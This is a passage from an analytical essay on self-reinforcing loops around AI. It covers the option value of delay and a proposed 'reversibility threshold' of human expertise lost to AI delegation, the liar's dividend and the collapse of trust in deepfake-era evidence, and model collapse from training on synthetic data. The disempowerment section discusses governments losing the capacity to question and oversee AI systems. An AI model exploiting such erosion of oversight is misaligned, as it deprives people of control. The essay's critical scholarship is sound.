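Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, though they measure it in different ways. The OECD would put it at $15 million here, the margin over the better of the two immediate decisions. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines it as the amount that new information adds once the agency has decided to wait, which is $25 million. By either measure the agency should wait, even if it is neutral about risk. But without new information, waiting would be worth only $90 million, and the agency should dismiss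 the inspectors at once.

The calculation so far assumes that the agency could never rebuild its inspectorate. If it could do so at the start of the second period, the value of dismissing the inspectors now would depend on the price:

| Cost of rebuilding ($ million) | Value of dismissing now | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible at any cost | 100 | 115 | 15 |
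| 70 or more | 100 | 115 | 15 |
| 60 | 105 | 115 | 10 |
| 50 | 110 | 115 | 5 |
| 40 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| 20 | 125 | 115 | −10 |

If rebuilding costs $60 million, waiting keeps two-thirds of its advantage, and if it costs $50 million, waiting keeps one-third. If it costs less than $40 million, the agency should dismiss the inspectors and rehire them if necessary. Caution can be justified even when a harm is reversible, but the case for it weakens as reversal gets cheaper.

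The top two rows are identical because rebuilding would raise the value of the second period by only $70 million, from $50 million to $120 million. An agency would not rebuild if it cost more than that, so the option to rebuild would be worth nothing.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it cannot recover but allows warming that it may be unable to undo. Similarly, an agency that delayed a much safer AI inspector might allow deaths that the AI would have prevented.

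### The proposed "reversibility threshold"

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that human institutions have a "reversibility threshold", a critical level of human capacity below which normal institutional processes can no longer restore that capacity. In the paper's scenario, governments use very capable AI to allocate resources. They spend more and more on visible crises and neglect prevention, so the experts who could question the AI leave or lose their skills. The governments then delegate more to the AI, which erodes their expertise further.

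The model behind the proposal multiplies capacity each year by 1 − δD − α. D is the share of decisions the government delegates, δ is the loss that delegation causes, and α is a further loss that applies only when people do not use their capacity. Sahoo sets δ at 8 percent and α at 9 percent. With full delegation and disuse, capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year, and about 6 percent is left after 15 years. In Sahoo's simulations, capacity reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years at other rates of loss. Because capacity reaches the threshold in every version, Sahoo concludes that the threshold is not an artefact of the chosen numbers.

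But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, whatever the rate of loss. It also treats capacity the same above and below the threshold. The irreversibility comes from a separate verbal argument that once capacity is low enough, rebuilding it would require so much investment, in competition with efficient AI systems, that it would be "rationally infeasible for institutions". That argument is about motives, and an institution may still be able to rebuild even if it thinks the investment isn't worthwhile.

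Sahoo's historical evidence has the same gap. By the paper's count, US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. That suggests Congress chose not to restore the money, but it does not show that Congress tried and failed. The classification is also doubtful, because the paper puts prevention at about 86 percent of all federal spending before the financial crisis. The government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5 percent.

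Sahoo could reply that a society which never has a reason to reverse course is stuck in practice, even if it could reverse course in theory. The safety agency example supports this reply, since a rebuilding cost of $71 million affects the agency's decision exactly as an impossibility would. Liebowitz and Margolis's doubts about politics also support it, because no entrepreneur can profit from selling a country a better government. People who no longer understood what their institutions used to do might also not ask for those functions to be restored.

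The reply establishes irreversibility, though, only if everyone with the power to act lacks a motive for the whole of the stated period. Britain's railways had no good reason to replace their wagons for decades, until nationalisation gave them one. Motives also depend on how far ahead people look. If the AI's dangerous faults would last for three periods instead of one, rebuilding the inspectorate would be worth up to $210 million instead of $70 million. Sahoo's own remedy is to protect budgets for prevention so that only a supermajority could change them. This relies on a legislature that can alter its agencies' incentives, and such a legislature could presumably also order them to rebuild later.

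The proposal is more convincing as a prediction that agencies with their present incentives will not rebuild lost expertise within a few decades. Such a failure would be serious, and researchers could test the prediction. The loss would become strictly irreversible only if the means of rebuilding disappeared in the meantime, including the people who knew the work, their records and the authority to order a change.

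## How synthetic media could make distrust of evidence reinforce itself

Deepfakes are recordings that AI has fabricated or altered. Most worry about them concerns the people who believe them, but the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) pointed out in *Deep Fakes* that they also help people deny things that are true. A politician recorded taking a bribe can say that a computer made the recording, a defence that would have sounded absurd before convincing fakes existed. Chesney and Citron call the benefit of such a denial the liar's dividend. It grows as the public learns about fakes, so a campaign that teaches people to be wary of video also makes genuine video easier to deny.

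Denying that evidence is real can help the accused even if nobody believes the denial. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which examines the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. The judges may eventually reject this claim, but the commander still benefits if the prosecution has to spend months proving the video genuine.

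Sometimes people cannot afford to defend genuine evidence against a claim that it is fake. In *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom*, Pfefferkorn (2020) imagines a lawsuit over police brutality in which a passer-by has filmed the incident clearly on a cheap phone. The officers' lawyers call the video a deepfake. The victim has no money for an expert, and the victim's lawyer expects the passer-by to do badly under cross-examination, so they withdraw the video even though it is genuine.

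If this happened often, distrust of recordings would reinforce itself. As people believe recordings less, real ones become easier to deny. Each honest person who stops sharing recordings also leaves fakes as a larger share of those that remain, which lowers belief further.

### Used cars and recordings

The economist George Akerlof described a similar process in the used-car trade. The seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", a car with hidden faults, but the buyer doesn't. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for a good car, so the owners of good cars keep them.

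Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows that this can destroy a market. Put into dollars, his example has cars worth anywhere from nothing to $2,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers will not pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them too, and the average car on sale is worth only about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

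Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of the people it cheats and the honest trade it drives away. For recordings, the equivalent of that lost trade is footage that people never film or never share. People still buy used cars, though, because guarantees and brand names give them other reasons to trust a seller. Akerlof's argument shows what can happen without such institutions.

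### A model of when honest people give up

A small model shows when the loop would produce a tipping point. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose that N honest people could each supply a genuine recording, and that F fakes are in circulation. Viewers cannot tell the two apart. This is a fair assumption for people without special tools, since research cited in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) found that their judgements can be close to chance. If A of the honest people are active, the probability that a given recording is genuine, which is also the credence viewers give it, is

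p = A/(A + F)

Being believed is worth 100 to each honest person, who supplies a recording if 100p exceeds the burden of doing so. That burden could include the work of verifying it, legal fees or the risk of retaliation.

If there are N = 1,000 bystanders, the burden of coming forward might be spread evenly among them from 0 to 100. Some already have a phone in their hand and nothing to fear, while others could lose their jobs. At a credence of p, a share p of them find it worthwhile to come forward, so A = Np. Putting this into the formula gives p = 1 − F/N. Credence therefore falls by 0.1 for every 100 extra fakes, without a sudden drop.

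A group of 1,000 professional investigators who all do similar work might have costs that run only from 40 to 60. Fakes dilute their recordings and lower credence, but none of them quits while credence stays above 0.6, which it does until there are 667 fakes, two-thirds of N. Beyond that point, the investigators with the highest costs quit, which lowers credence further and makes others quit. With 700 fakes, the number at work falls from 1,000 to 941, then 867, 767, 614, 337 and finally 0.

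| Fakes in circulation | Credence in bystanders' recordings | Credence in investigators' recordings, as fakes increase | Credence in investigators' recordings, as fakes decrease after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 660 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 700 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The feedback gain explains the difference. When 500 fakes are circulating, each bystander who drops out causes an average of about 0.5 more to drop out, and the gain reaches 1 only when there are as many fakes as bystanders. Among the investigators, the gain is zero until the first one quits, because nobody else is close to quitting, and then it jumps to 1.2. Before the collapse, the public believes the investigators' work more than the bystanders' recordings, so anyone judging by a survey of trust would think the bystanders had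 the more serious problem.

After the collapse, removing some of the fakes does not bring the investigators back. Anyone who resumed work alone would be one honest source among hundreds of fakes, and would earn far less than 40, the lowest cost of working for any investigator. This is hysteresis, but a coordinated effort can reverse the loss. Removing fakes reduces the number of investigators who must restart together for supply to recover, from more than 500 when 500 fakes are left to about 71 when 100 are left.

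Whether the same loop tips depends on how the costs are spread, and most of all on the lowest costs. If the investigators' costs ran from 10 to 90, some would quit early and the rest would quit suddenly at about 584 fakes, when credence had already fallen to 0.32. The drop would be smaller, but it would disappear only if some people could supply evidence at almost no cost. The supply of casual phone footage may therefore be less likely to collapse suddenly than the supply of long investigations in war zones.

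The real loop could be weaker than the one in the model for several reasons. The model fixes the number of fakes, but a forger who wants to be believed gains less when credence falls. If the number of active forgers fell in proportion to credence, it would take roughly 1,100 potential forgers, instead of 667, to make the investigators give up. Forgers who only want to spread doubt would not have this reason to stop. Real viewers also know something about who made a recording, and many honest people would film an atrocity whether or not they expected anyone to believe them.

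Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that voters mostly don't adjust their beliefs to the share of fakes, and that fakes do harm by giving people an excuse to disbelieve genuine recordings they dislike. If so, doubt would depend on political loyalty, and the share of fakes would matter less than it does in the model.

Nobody has measured the costs or the number of fakes that the model would need as inputs. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. At a credence of 0.5, half of the bystanders would still turn out, but investigators start to give up once credence falls to 0.6. However, most popular content isn't offered as evidence of anything, so Farid's estimate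 can't be used directly in the formula.

### Signed recordings

Governments have focused on the fakes themselves. Darapaneni and colleagues report that India has required platforms to label synthetic content since February 2026, and that the EU has required people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it since August 2026. Such rules reduce F if forgers obey them. A more lasting remedy would help viewers tell genuine recordings from fakes, because the loop depends on viewers being unable to do so.

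One way to do this is to attach a signature to a recording when someone makes it. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the camera or software adds a record of the file's origin and any edits, and signs it cryptographically so that tampering invalidates the signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition behind C2PA, stresses that a valid signature does not prove that the content is true. Viewers still have to trust the signer, because a video of an actor pretending to be wounded can also carry a valid signature.

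Signatures also make unsigned recordings less credible, as an example using figures from Darapaneni and colleagues shows. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 political recordings are fake, and that detection software catches 90 percent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. Without signatures, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass the software, so a recording that passes is 96 percent likely to be genuine. If 90 percent of the genuine recordings are signed, only about 67 unsigned genuine ones pass, along with the same 30 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes is 69 percent likely to be genuine.

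Darapaneni and colleagues think signatures are meant to work this way, because it penalizes not signing. The penalty falls on people like Pfefferkorn's passer-by, whose cheap phone could not sign the film, while the officers' body cameras could sign theirs. In Akerlof's terms, some owners of good cars have moved to a better market and left the other honest sellers among the lemons. Signatures could therefore protect most evidence and still hasten a collapse of trust in the rest. Affordable signing would reduce the danger, and Young and colleagues note that California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer it from 2028.

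Anyone can strip a signature from a file, and messaging services such as WhatsApp remove the accompanying data by default. Young and colleagues found that an offline camera cannot provide high-confidence proof unless it contains secure hardware. Only 20 of the 60 combinations of signatures, hidden watermarks and digital fingerprints they tested gave high-confidence results, according to the technology site The Decoder.

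They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. In one, an attacker makes minimal edits to a real photograph. If verification software then reports only that someone has altered the picture, a liar has better grounds for denial than before. Young and colleagues recommend that such software show which part of the image has changed.

### People who vouch for evidence

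A newspaper with a good reputation can make a recording credible without any new technology. Akerlof explains that brand names work because a buyer who feels cheated can stop buying, so the seller has something to lose. A newspaper that publishes a fake risks its reputation, and readers who know this can trust its footage more than an anonymous clip. In the model, its recordings leave the common pool, as signed ones do.

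This depends on the newspaper's ability to check what it publishes. Nearly a quarter of what the British charity Full Fact checks is now AI-generated false content, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Expertise may not be enough either, because deepfakes now evade detection tools that Farid created, as Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports. Chesney and Citron expect some people to send journalists fakes as a trap. An editor who fears this may hold back genuine footage, so the loop can operate inside the newspaper too.

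Intermediaries also help only people who trust them. Akerlof warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power. If a few organisations decide which recordings count as real, anyone who dislikes a decision can easily attack the organisation that made it.

Witnesses are more widely available. Someone who was there can confirm that a recording shows what happened, and American courts have long accepted such testimony to authenticate recordings. Someone who falsely calls the recording fake then has to discredit the witness as well as the file. But sometimes nobody saw what a security camera recorded, and a witness may be frightened or have a criminal record. Pfefferkorn also fears that jurors who have heard of authentication software will expect to see its results and give less weight to a witness's word.

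People who cannot find a witness may have to give up their privacy. To rebut a claim of fakery, they might need to hand over location records or biometric data, according to *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of security research. Chesney and Citron predicted that companies would go further and sell customers tamper-proof logs of their whole lives, which could serve as alibis. They advised against encouraging this, because anyone who declined to keep a log might seem to have something to hide. In the model, losing privacy is another burden of supplying evidence, so a remedy that requires giving up privacy could deter some honest people from supplying it.

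### Penalties for false denial

The law could also make lying more expensive. For this to work, a false claim must cost more to sustain than it gains, a condition derived in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which applies Akerlof's argument to AI agents that advertise their own skills. The same condition applies to false denials. If a false denial is worth $1 million to a company and courts punish one in five, the fine has to exceed $5 million.

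Existing rules are much weaker. American lawyers may not make frivolous arguments, but Pfefferkorn notes that an argument is frivolous only if it is baseless and the lawyer made it without reasonable inquiry. Lawyers can therefore often hint that a video might be fake without breaking the rule. Pfefferkorn still expects courts to cope, as they did with earlier forgeries, and opposes stricter tests for video because poorer litigants would find them hardest to meet. Attempts to claim the liar's dividend in court have so far failed, according to Tech Policy Press, but no judge reviews a politician's claim on television that a recording is fake.

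Penalties for false denials also depend on the other remedies, because a court can impose them only after someone has proved the recording genuine. The threat is therefore weakest when evidence is hardest to authenticate. Large fines would also frighten real victims of deepfakes who can't prove the recordings are fake.

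## What studies show about trust in genuine evidence

Researchers have tested tens of thousands of people to see whether they can recognise fakes and whether fakes make them doubt genuine recordings. Researchers have hardly studied whether that doubt discourages honest people from supplying or checking evidence, which would make distrust reinforce itself.

### How well people recognise fakes

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, invited readers to take a quiz in early 2025. About 8,500 readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. They were right 28 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers wanted to show readers how hard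 the task is, so they may have picked unusually good fakes.

People do little better with video. Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues (2026) showed people silent clips, some made with the 2025 versions of Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora. Participants classified 52.4 percent correctly, while guessing would average 50 percent. They did best on crowds and worst on human faces. This was a small student project with a convenience sample, so the exact figure means little, but newer video generators have presumably made the task harder. Yet most Americans are highly confident that they can spot AI images and video, according to a spring 2026 Yale poll described in The Nation (2026).

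These results support the assumption that viewers without special tools cannot tell fakes from genuine recordings. They do not show that viewers doubt genuine recordings, because people who don't realize they can't tell the difference may believe everything.

### Politicians who call true stories fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test of the liar's dividend, five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read or watched a real news story about one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants saw no response from the politician. Others saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another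 blamed political opponents.

Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the gain in support compared with silence, in standard deviations. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| False claim | Text, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Feb 2021 | Video, Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
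| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

A politician who falsely calls a written story misinformation gains support, and the gain is substantial for a single statement. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read a story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw the politician falsely claim the story was misinformation.

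The claims worked against video in one case out of four. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons why that case came in the later experiment. By then, the share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 percent to 8 percent. The experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The comparison between text and video is imperfect, because politicians only had to deny a written story but had to claim that somebody had fabricated a video, which is harder to believe.

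It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on AI. In another of the experiments, 2,996 people read a story followed by an apology, a plain denial or a claim of misinformation. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians benefited from denying things long before deepfakes, and claiming misinformation may not help them much more. Or the spread of fakes may have made plain denials more believable too, which the experiment could not test.

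The dividend extended beyond the politician's own party. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people in that party and by 0.17 among people in the other party. This counts against the view that fakes merely give partisans an excuse to ignore what they dislike. False claims also reduced belief that the politician had really made the remark. When asked directly, 44 percent of people who saw no response believed he or she had made it, compared with about 35 percent of those who saw a false claim. Earlier experiments in the series asked a vaguer question and found no clear change.

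A newer experiment found a much larger liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. They rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 3.0 on a seven-point scale after the apology and 4.1 to 4.4 after the lie. Those who read the lie were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

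Grohmann and colleagues suspect that the earlier study underestimated the dividend because many of its American participants already knew the videos. But their own study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, which slurred speech alone doesn't prove, so part of the gap between lying and apologizing may come from the damage from confessing. Their analysis is consistent with this, because only about a sixth of the lie's advantage was linked to a stronger belief that the video was fake.

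Falsely claiming that evidence is fake therefore clearly helps against written reports and sometimes against video. All the video data come from before mid-2024, when convincing fakes were rarer, so the claim may work better now.

### Doubt that spreads to genuine material

People can also start to doubt genuine recordings just by learning that fakes exist, even when no one falsely calls those recordings fake. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested this in 2020 (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022). They filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and they made a deepfake of the same speech. About 1,400 people watched one of the two versions, half of them with a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

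The warning raised the share of viewers who called the deepfake a fake from 24 percent to 35 percent. But it also made people more likely to reject the real speech, so they became no better at telling the two apart. In a second experiment, with 1,925 people, the same warning made viewers doubt a real 2002 video in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights, and it changed what they thought his position was.

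Warnings about newer AI tools have had a similar but smaller effect. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute film on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a false news story. Everyone then judged eight news items, half of them genuine. The film raised the odds that a viewer would call an item fake by 16 percent, roughly a rise from 50 to 54 in every 100 answers, and the increase was about the same for genuine and false items. People who saw no film also leaned slightly towards calling news fake, which Tulin and colleagues think may be due to repeated warnings in everyday life.

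In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) found that watching realistic AI videos lowered viewers' confidence in authentic ones, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were synthetic. If this finding holds up, labels on synthetic content will prevent people from being deceived by it but won't stop it from reducing their trust in genuine content.

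Other experiments show that this side effect is avoidable. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people detect fake images without making them more suspicious of real ones. In an earlier study the paper discusses, participants trained repeatedly on flaws in fakes and then tended to see real images as fake too, probably because the training contained no real images. Learning what to look for can make people more accurate without the general suspicion that comes from learning only that fakes exist.

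Even a general warning does not always make viewers more likely to say that a video is fake. It had no such effect in three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, though it did make viewers less convinced of the guilt of a person shown confessing. People can apparently give a recording less weight without deciding that it is false, so surveys that measure only whether people think a recording is real may miss some of the damage.

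The evidence that doubt spreads is fairly good, but nearly all of it comes from people who answered questions minutes after a warning. Results from one country also may not hold in another. *False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) found that a deepfake of a collapsing bridge increased distrust of the government among Americans but not among Singaporeans.

### Genuine recordings that people called fake

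During Sudan's civil war, a politician named Ardol posted that a recording was AI-generated, arguing that samples of the speakers' voices were publicly available and that software could now imitate even the dead. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that investigations established the recording was authentic. Most people who commented on Ardol's post had already rejected his claim because they thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local jargon, which was a sensible reason at the time but becomes weaker as AI improves.

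In 2021, police in Pennsylvania wrongly accused a woman of fabricating a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. According to Ternovski and colleagues, forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". The possibility of a deepfake was enough to make a real video the basis of a criminal accusation, even though nobody was trying to claim a liar's dividend.

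The most serious consequences came in Gabon, after a video appeared to show the president in good health. The allegation that it was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues. The coup took place in January 2019, so suspicion of deepfakes was already doing harm when few people could make a convincing one.

Some claims of AI fakery are too vague to resolve. After the French riots of October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not identify the images. Fact-checkers did find fake footage of the riots, such as a clip of flags on the Eiffel Tower, so Macron may well have been right. But much of the violence was real, and viewers could apply his accusation to any recording they chose.

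In Sudan, Pennsylvania and the Netanyahu affair, people examined the evidence and established that it was genuine. This is encouraging, but such cases become known because somebody investigated them. Researchers can't study a case if the witness deleted the video, thinking nobody would believe it.

### Trust in news before and after generative AI

If AI had started a collapse of trust, surveys might show a decline that began or sped up when AI tools spread. The longest American series, from the polling company Gallup, shows a much older decline. The share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72 percent in 1976 to 34 percent in the autumn of 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and to 28 percent in 2025. So 38 of the 44 percentage points of decline came before most people had used generative AI. The decline has not sped up since. Trust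 fell by 11 points in the four years before ChatGPT and by 6 in the three years after it.

The Reuters Institute at Oxford, which surveys dozens of countries every year, found that 40 percent of people trusted most news most of the time in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Synthetic images and video improved greatly in those years. Trust might have risen without that improvement, but the figures show no sign of a tipping point.

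Worry about altered images is also older than the current tools. In a 2019 survey cited by Schiff and colleagues, 90 percent of Americans said that altered videos and images cause confusion. Politicians were already exploiting that worry. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his own offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes". Experts had confirmed the evidence in both cases.

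Trust in news is only a rough guide to trust in recordings. Someone may distrust newspapers because of political bias and still believe a clip filmed on a neighbour's phone. To measure trust in recordings, a survey would have to show people comparable genuine clips year after year, which neither Gallup nor the Reuters Institute does.

### Whether distrust feeds on itself

Neither deception nor successful denial is evidence of a reinforcing loop. A con artist may fool people every day without making the next victim any easier to fool. The charity Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 pieces of AI misinformation and judged that 94 of them gave a substantially false impression. Those pieces gave the public more reason for distrust, but the report did not measure whether trust fell.

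In one short version of the loop, each false denial would lower trust in the media, making the next denial more believable. Schiff and colleagues expected to find this drop in trust, but false claims of misinformation had no clear effect on it compared with silence, whether the story was in text or on video. Trust was lower after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporting was right.

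Grohmann and colleagues also found no effect on trust in the media, although participants who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less. Thinking the video was fake may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the media may have been quicker to call it fake. With 182 participants, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Even the larger American experiments might have missed a much smaller loss of trust, which could matter if it built up over hundreds of denials.

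The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, with 17,199 readers, was large enough to detect such a small loss, and it also recorded what readers did afterwards. Half took the quiz on AI pictures, and the rest took an easier one about where real pictures had been taken. The AI quiz made readers much more worried about misinformation and lowered their trust in every news source they rated, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations.

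Yet those readers then used the newspaper more. Compared with the other group, their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5 percent over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions after five months. Campante and colleagues explain that fakes damage unreliable sources more than reliable ones, so a good newspaper can become more valuable to readers even as they trust it a little less. They estimate that the lower cancellation rate would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

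Doubt brought in money that could pay for more verification, which is balancing feedback at the point where the loop most depends on reinforcement. But 94 percent of the participants were already subscribers, and visits rose only among heavy readers. People with no newspaper they trust may react to doubt by giving up on news. The result also doesn't cover bystanders with phones, who have no subscribers to reward them.

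To show that distrust reinforces itself, researchers would have to track both belief in genuine footage and the supply of it for years. They could show the same panel of people new genuine clips every few months and record how many they believed. Over the same period, they would need to count the fakes in circulation and measure how much footage witnesses offered to newsrooms and courts and how much those institutions spent on checking it. If distrust does reinforce itself, a fall in belief should be followed by a fall in the supply of genuine footage and then by a further fall in belief, even if the number of fakes stays the same.

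A famous hoax could test whether the feedback gain is above 1. If doubt about genuine clips jumped afterward and then returned to its old level, the gain would be below 1, at least for a shock of that size. If doubt kept growing for months without new fakes, that would be strong evidence of a gain above 1.

Nobody appears to have measured the same people's trust in genuine evidence repeatedly over time. Tulin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time, and suggest that volunteers could donate their browsing data so that researchers could reconstruct how often they had encountered warnings about AI. Campante and colleagues came closest, tracking subscriptions for 11 months, but they did not measure the same readers' trust again. A survey in February 2026 found no effect of their quiz on worry or trust, but it used a different and much smaller sample, so it cannot show whether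 the original readers' doubts faded.

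## Damage to shared knowledge when AI output becomes its own source

Shared knowledge could also deteriorate through feedback, even if everyone trusted what they read. Companies train AI models on text from the internet, and those models now write much of the new text there. If each generation of models learns from the output of the last, errors may build up. People who get answers from AI may also stop writing the explanations that later readers and models need.

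### Models trained on their own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues defined model collapse as a process in which models learn from data that earlier models generated and reflect the original data less and less accurately. Rare things disappear first. Later, the output becomes narrow and looks little like what people wrote.

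Rare things disappear because every sample misses some of them. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and that each new model learns only from 100 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it.

A bell curve, or normal distribution, narrows in a similar way when each new curve is fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the previous one. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) simulates chains of this kind. The usual fit measures spread around the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the previous curve's average does, so the fitted variance is on average 1 percent lower than the previous curve's. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original, and after 500 rounds it is under 1 percent.

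Statisticians can correct the 1 percent bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. Chance errors multiply, so they don't cancel out. A variance estimate from 100 numbers is typically off by about 14 percent, and a rise of 14 percent followed by a fall of 14 percent leaves only 98 percent of the original variance.

They also tested a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations learned only from the previous generation's output, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also saw a random 10 percent of the real text, performance fell only slightly.

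The bell-curve example has no tipping point. The curve loses a similar proportion of its variance in every round, and anyone who kept the first 100 numbers can start again.

### Why keeping the old data helps

In the experiments with the worst results, researchers discarded the old data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this method with keeping the real data and adding each round's synthetic data to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. Error rose when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

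They also proved that in linear regression, if each round's data replace the previous round's, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulate instead, round i supplies only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much error as the first round's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times the error after the first round.

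| Rounds | Expected variance left in the bell curve | Regression error if data are replaced | Regression error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 37% | 100 | 1.63 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 500 | 1.64 |

Using more purely synthetic data slows the growth of error, but the error still grows without limit. In the experiments, even when data accumulated, a model that generated faces kept the main differences between people but stopped producing details such as glasses.

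Accumulation is closer to what happens in practice. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that existing web data isn't deleted after a model is trained. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, if each round's sample is large enough. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast, though the paper's examples of this are artificial.

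Some recent work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that error stays bounded, because a bounded error may still be too high. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls recovery "nearly impossible" once a model has collapsed, though a developer who still has the original data or an earlier copy of the model does not need to repair the collapsed one.

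Developers now use synthetic data deliberately. For ordinary text, which has no automatic check for answers, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes synthetic data as a supplement to real data, often made by rephrasing it, that mainly makes training more efficient. The paper adds that training only on generated text can make models worse. In games, algorithm design and formal mathematics, a program can check each output, so developers can discard the errors and train on the rest. This selection adds information the model did not already have. Models have kept improving rapidly while AI text has spread across the web, which is good evidence that developers can manage the problem for now.

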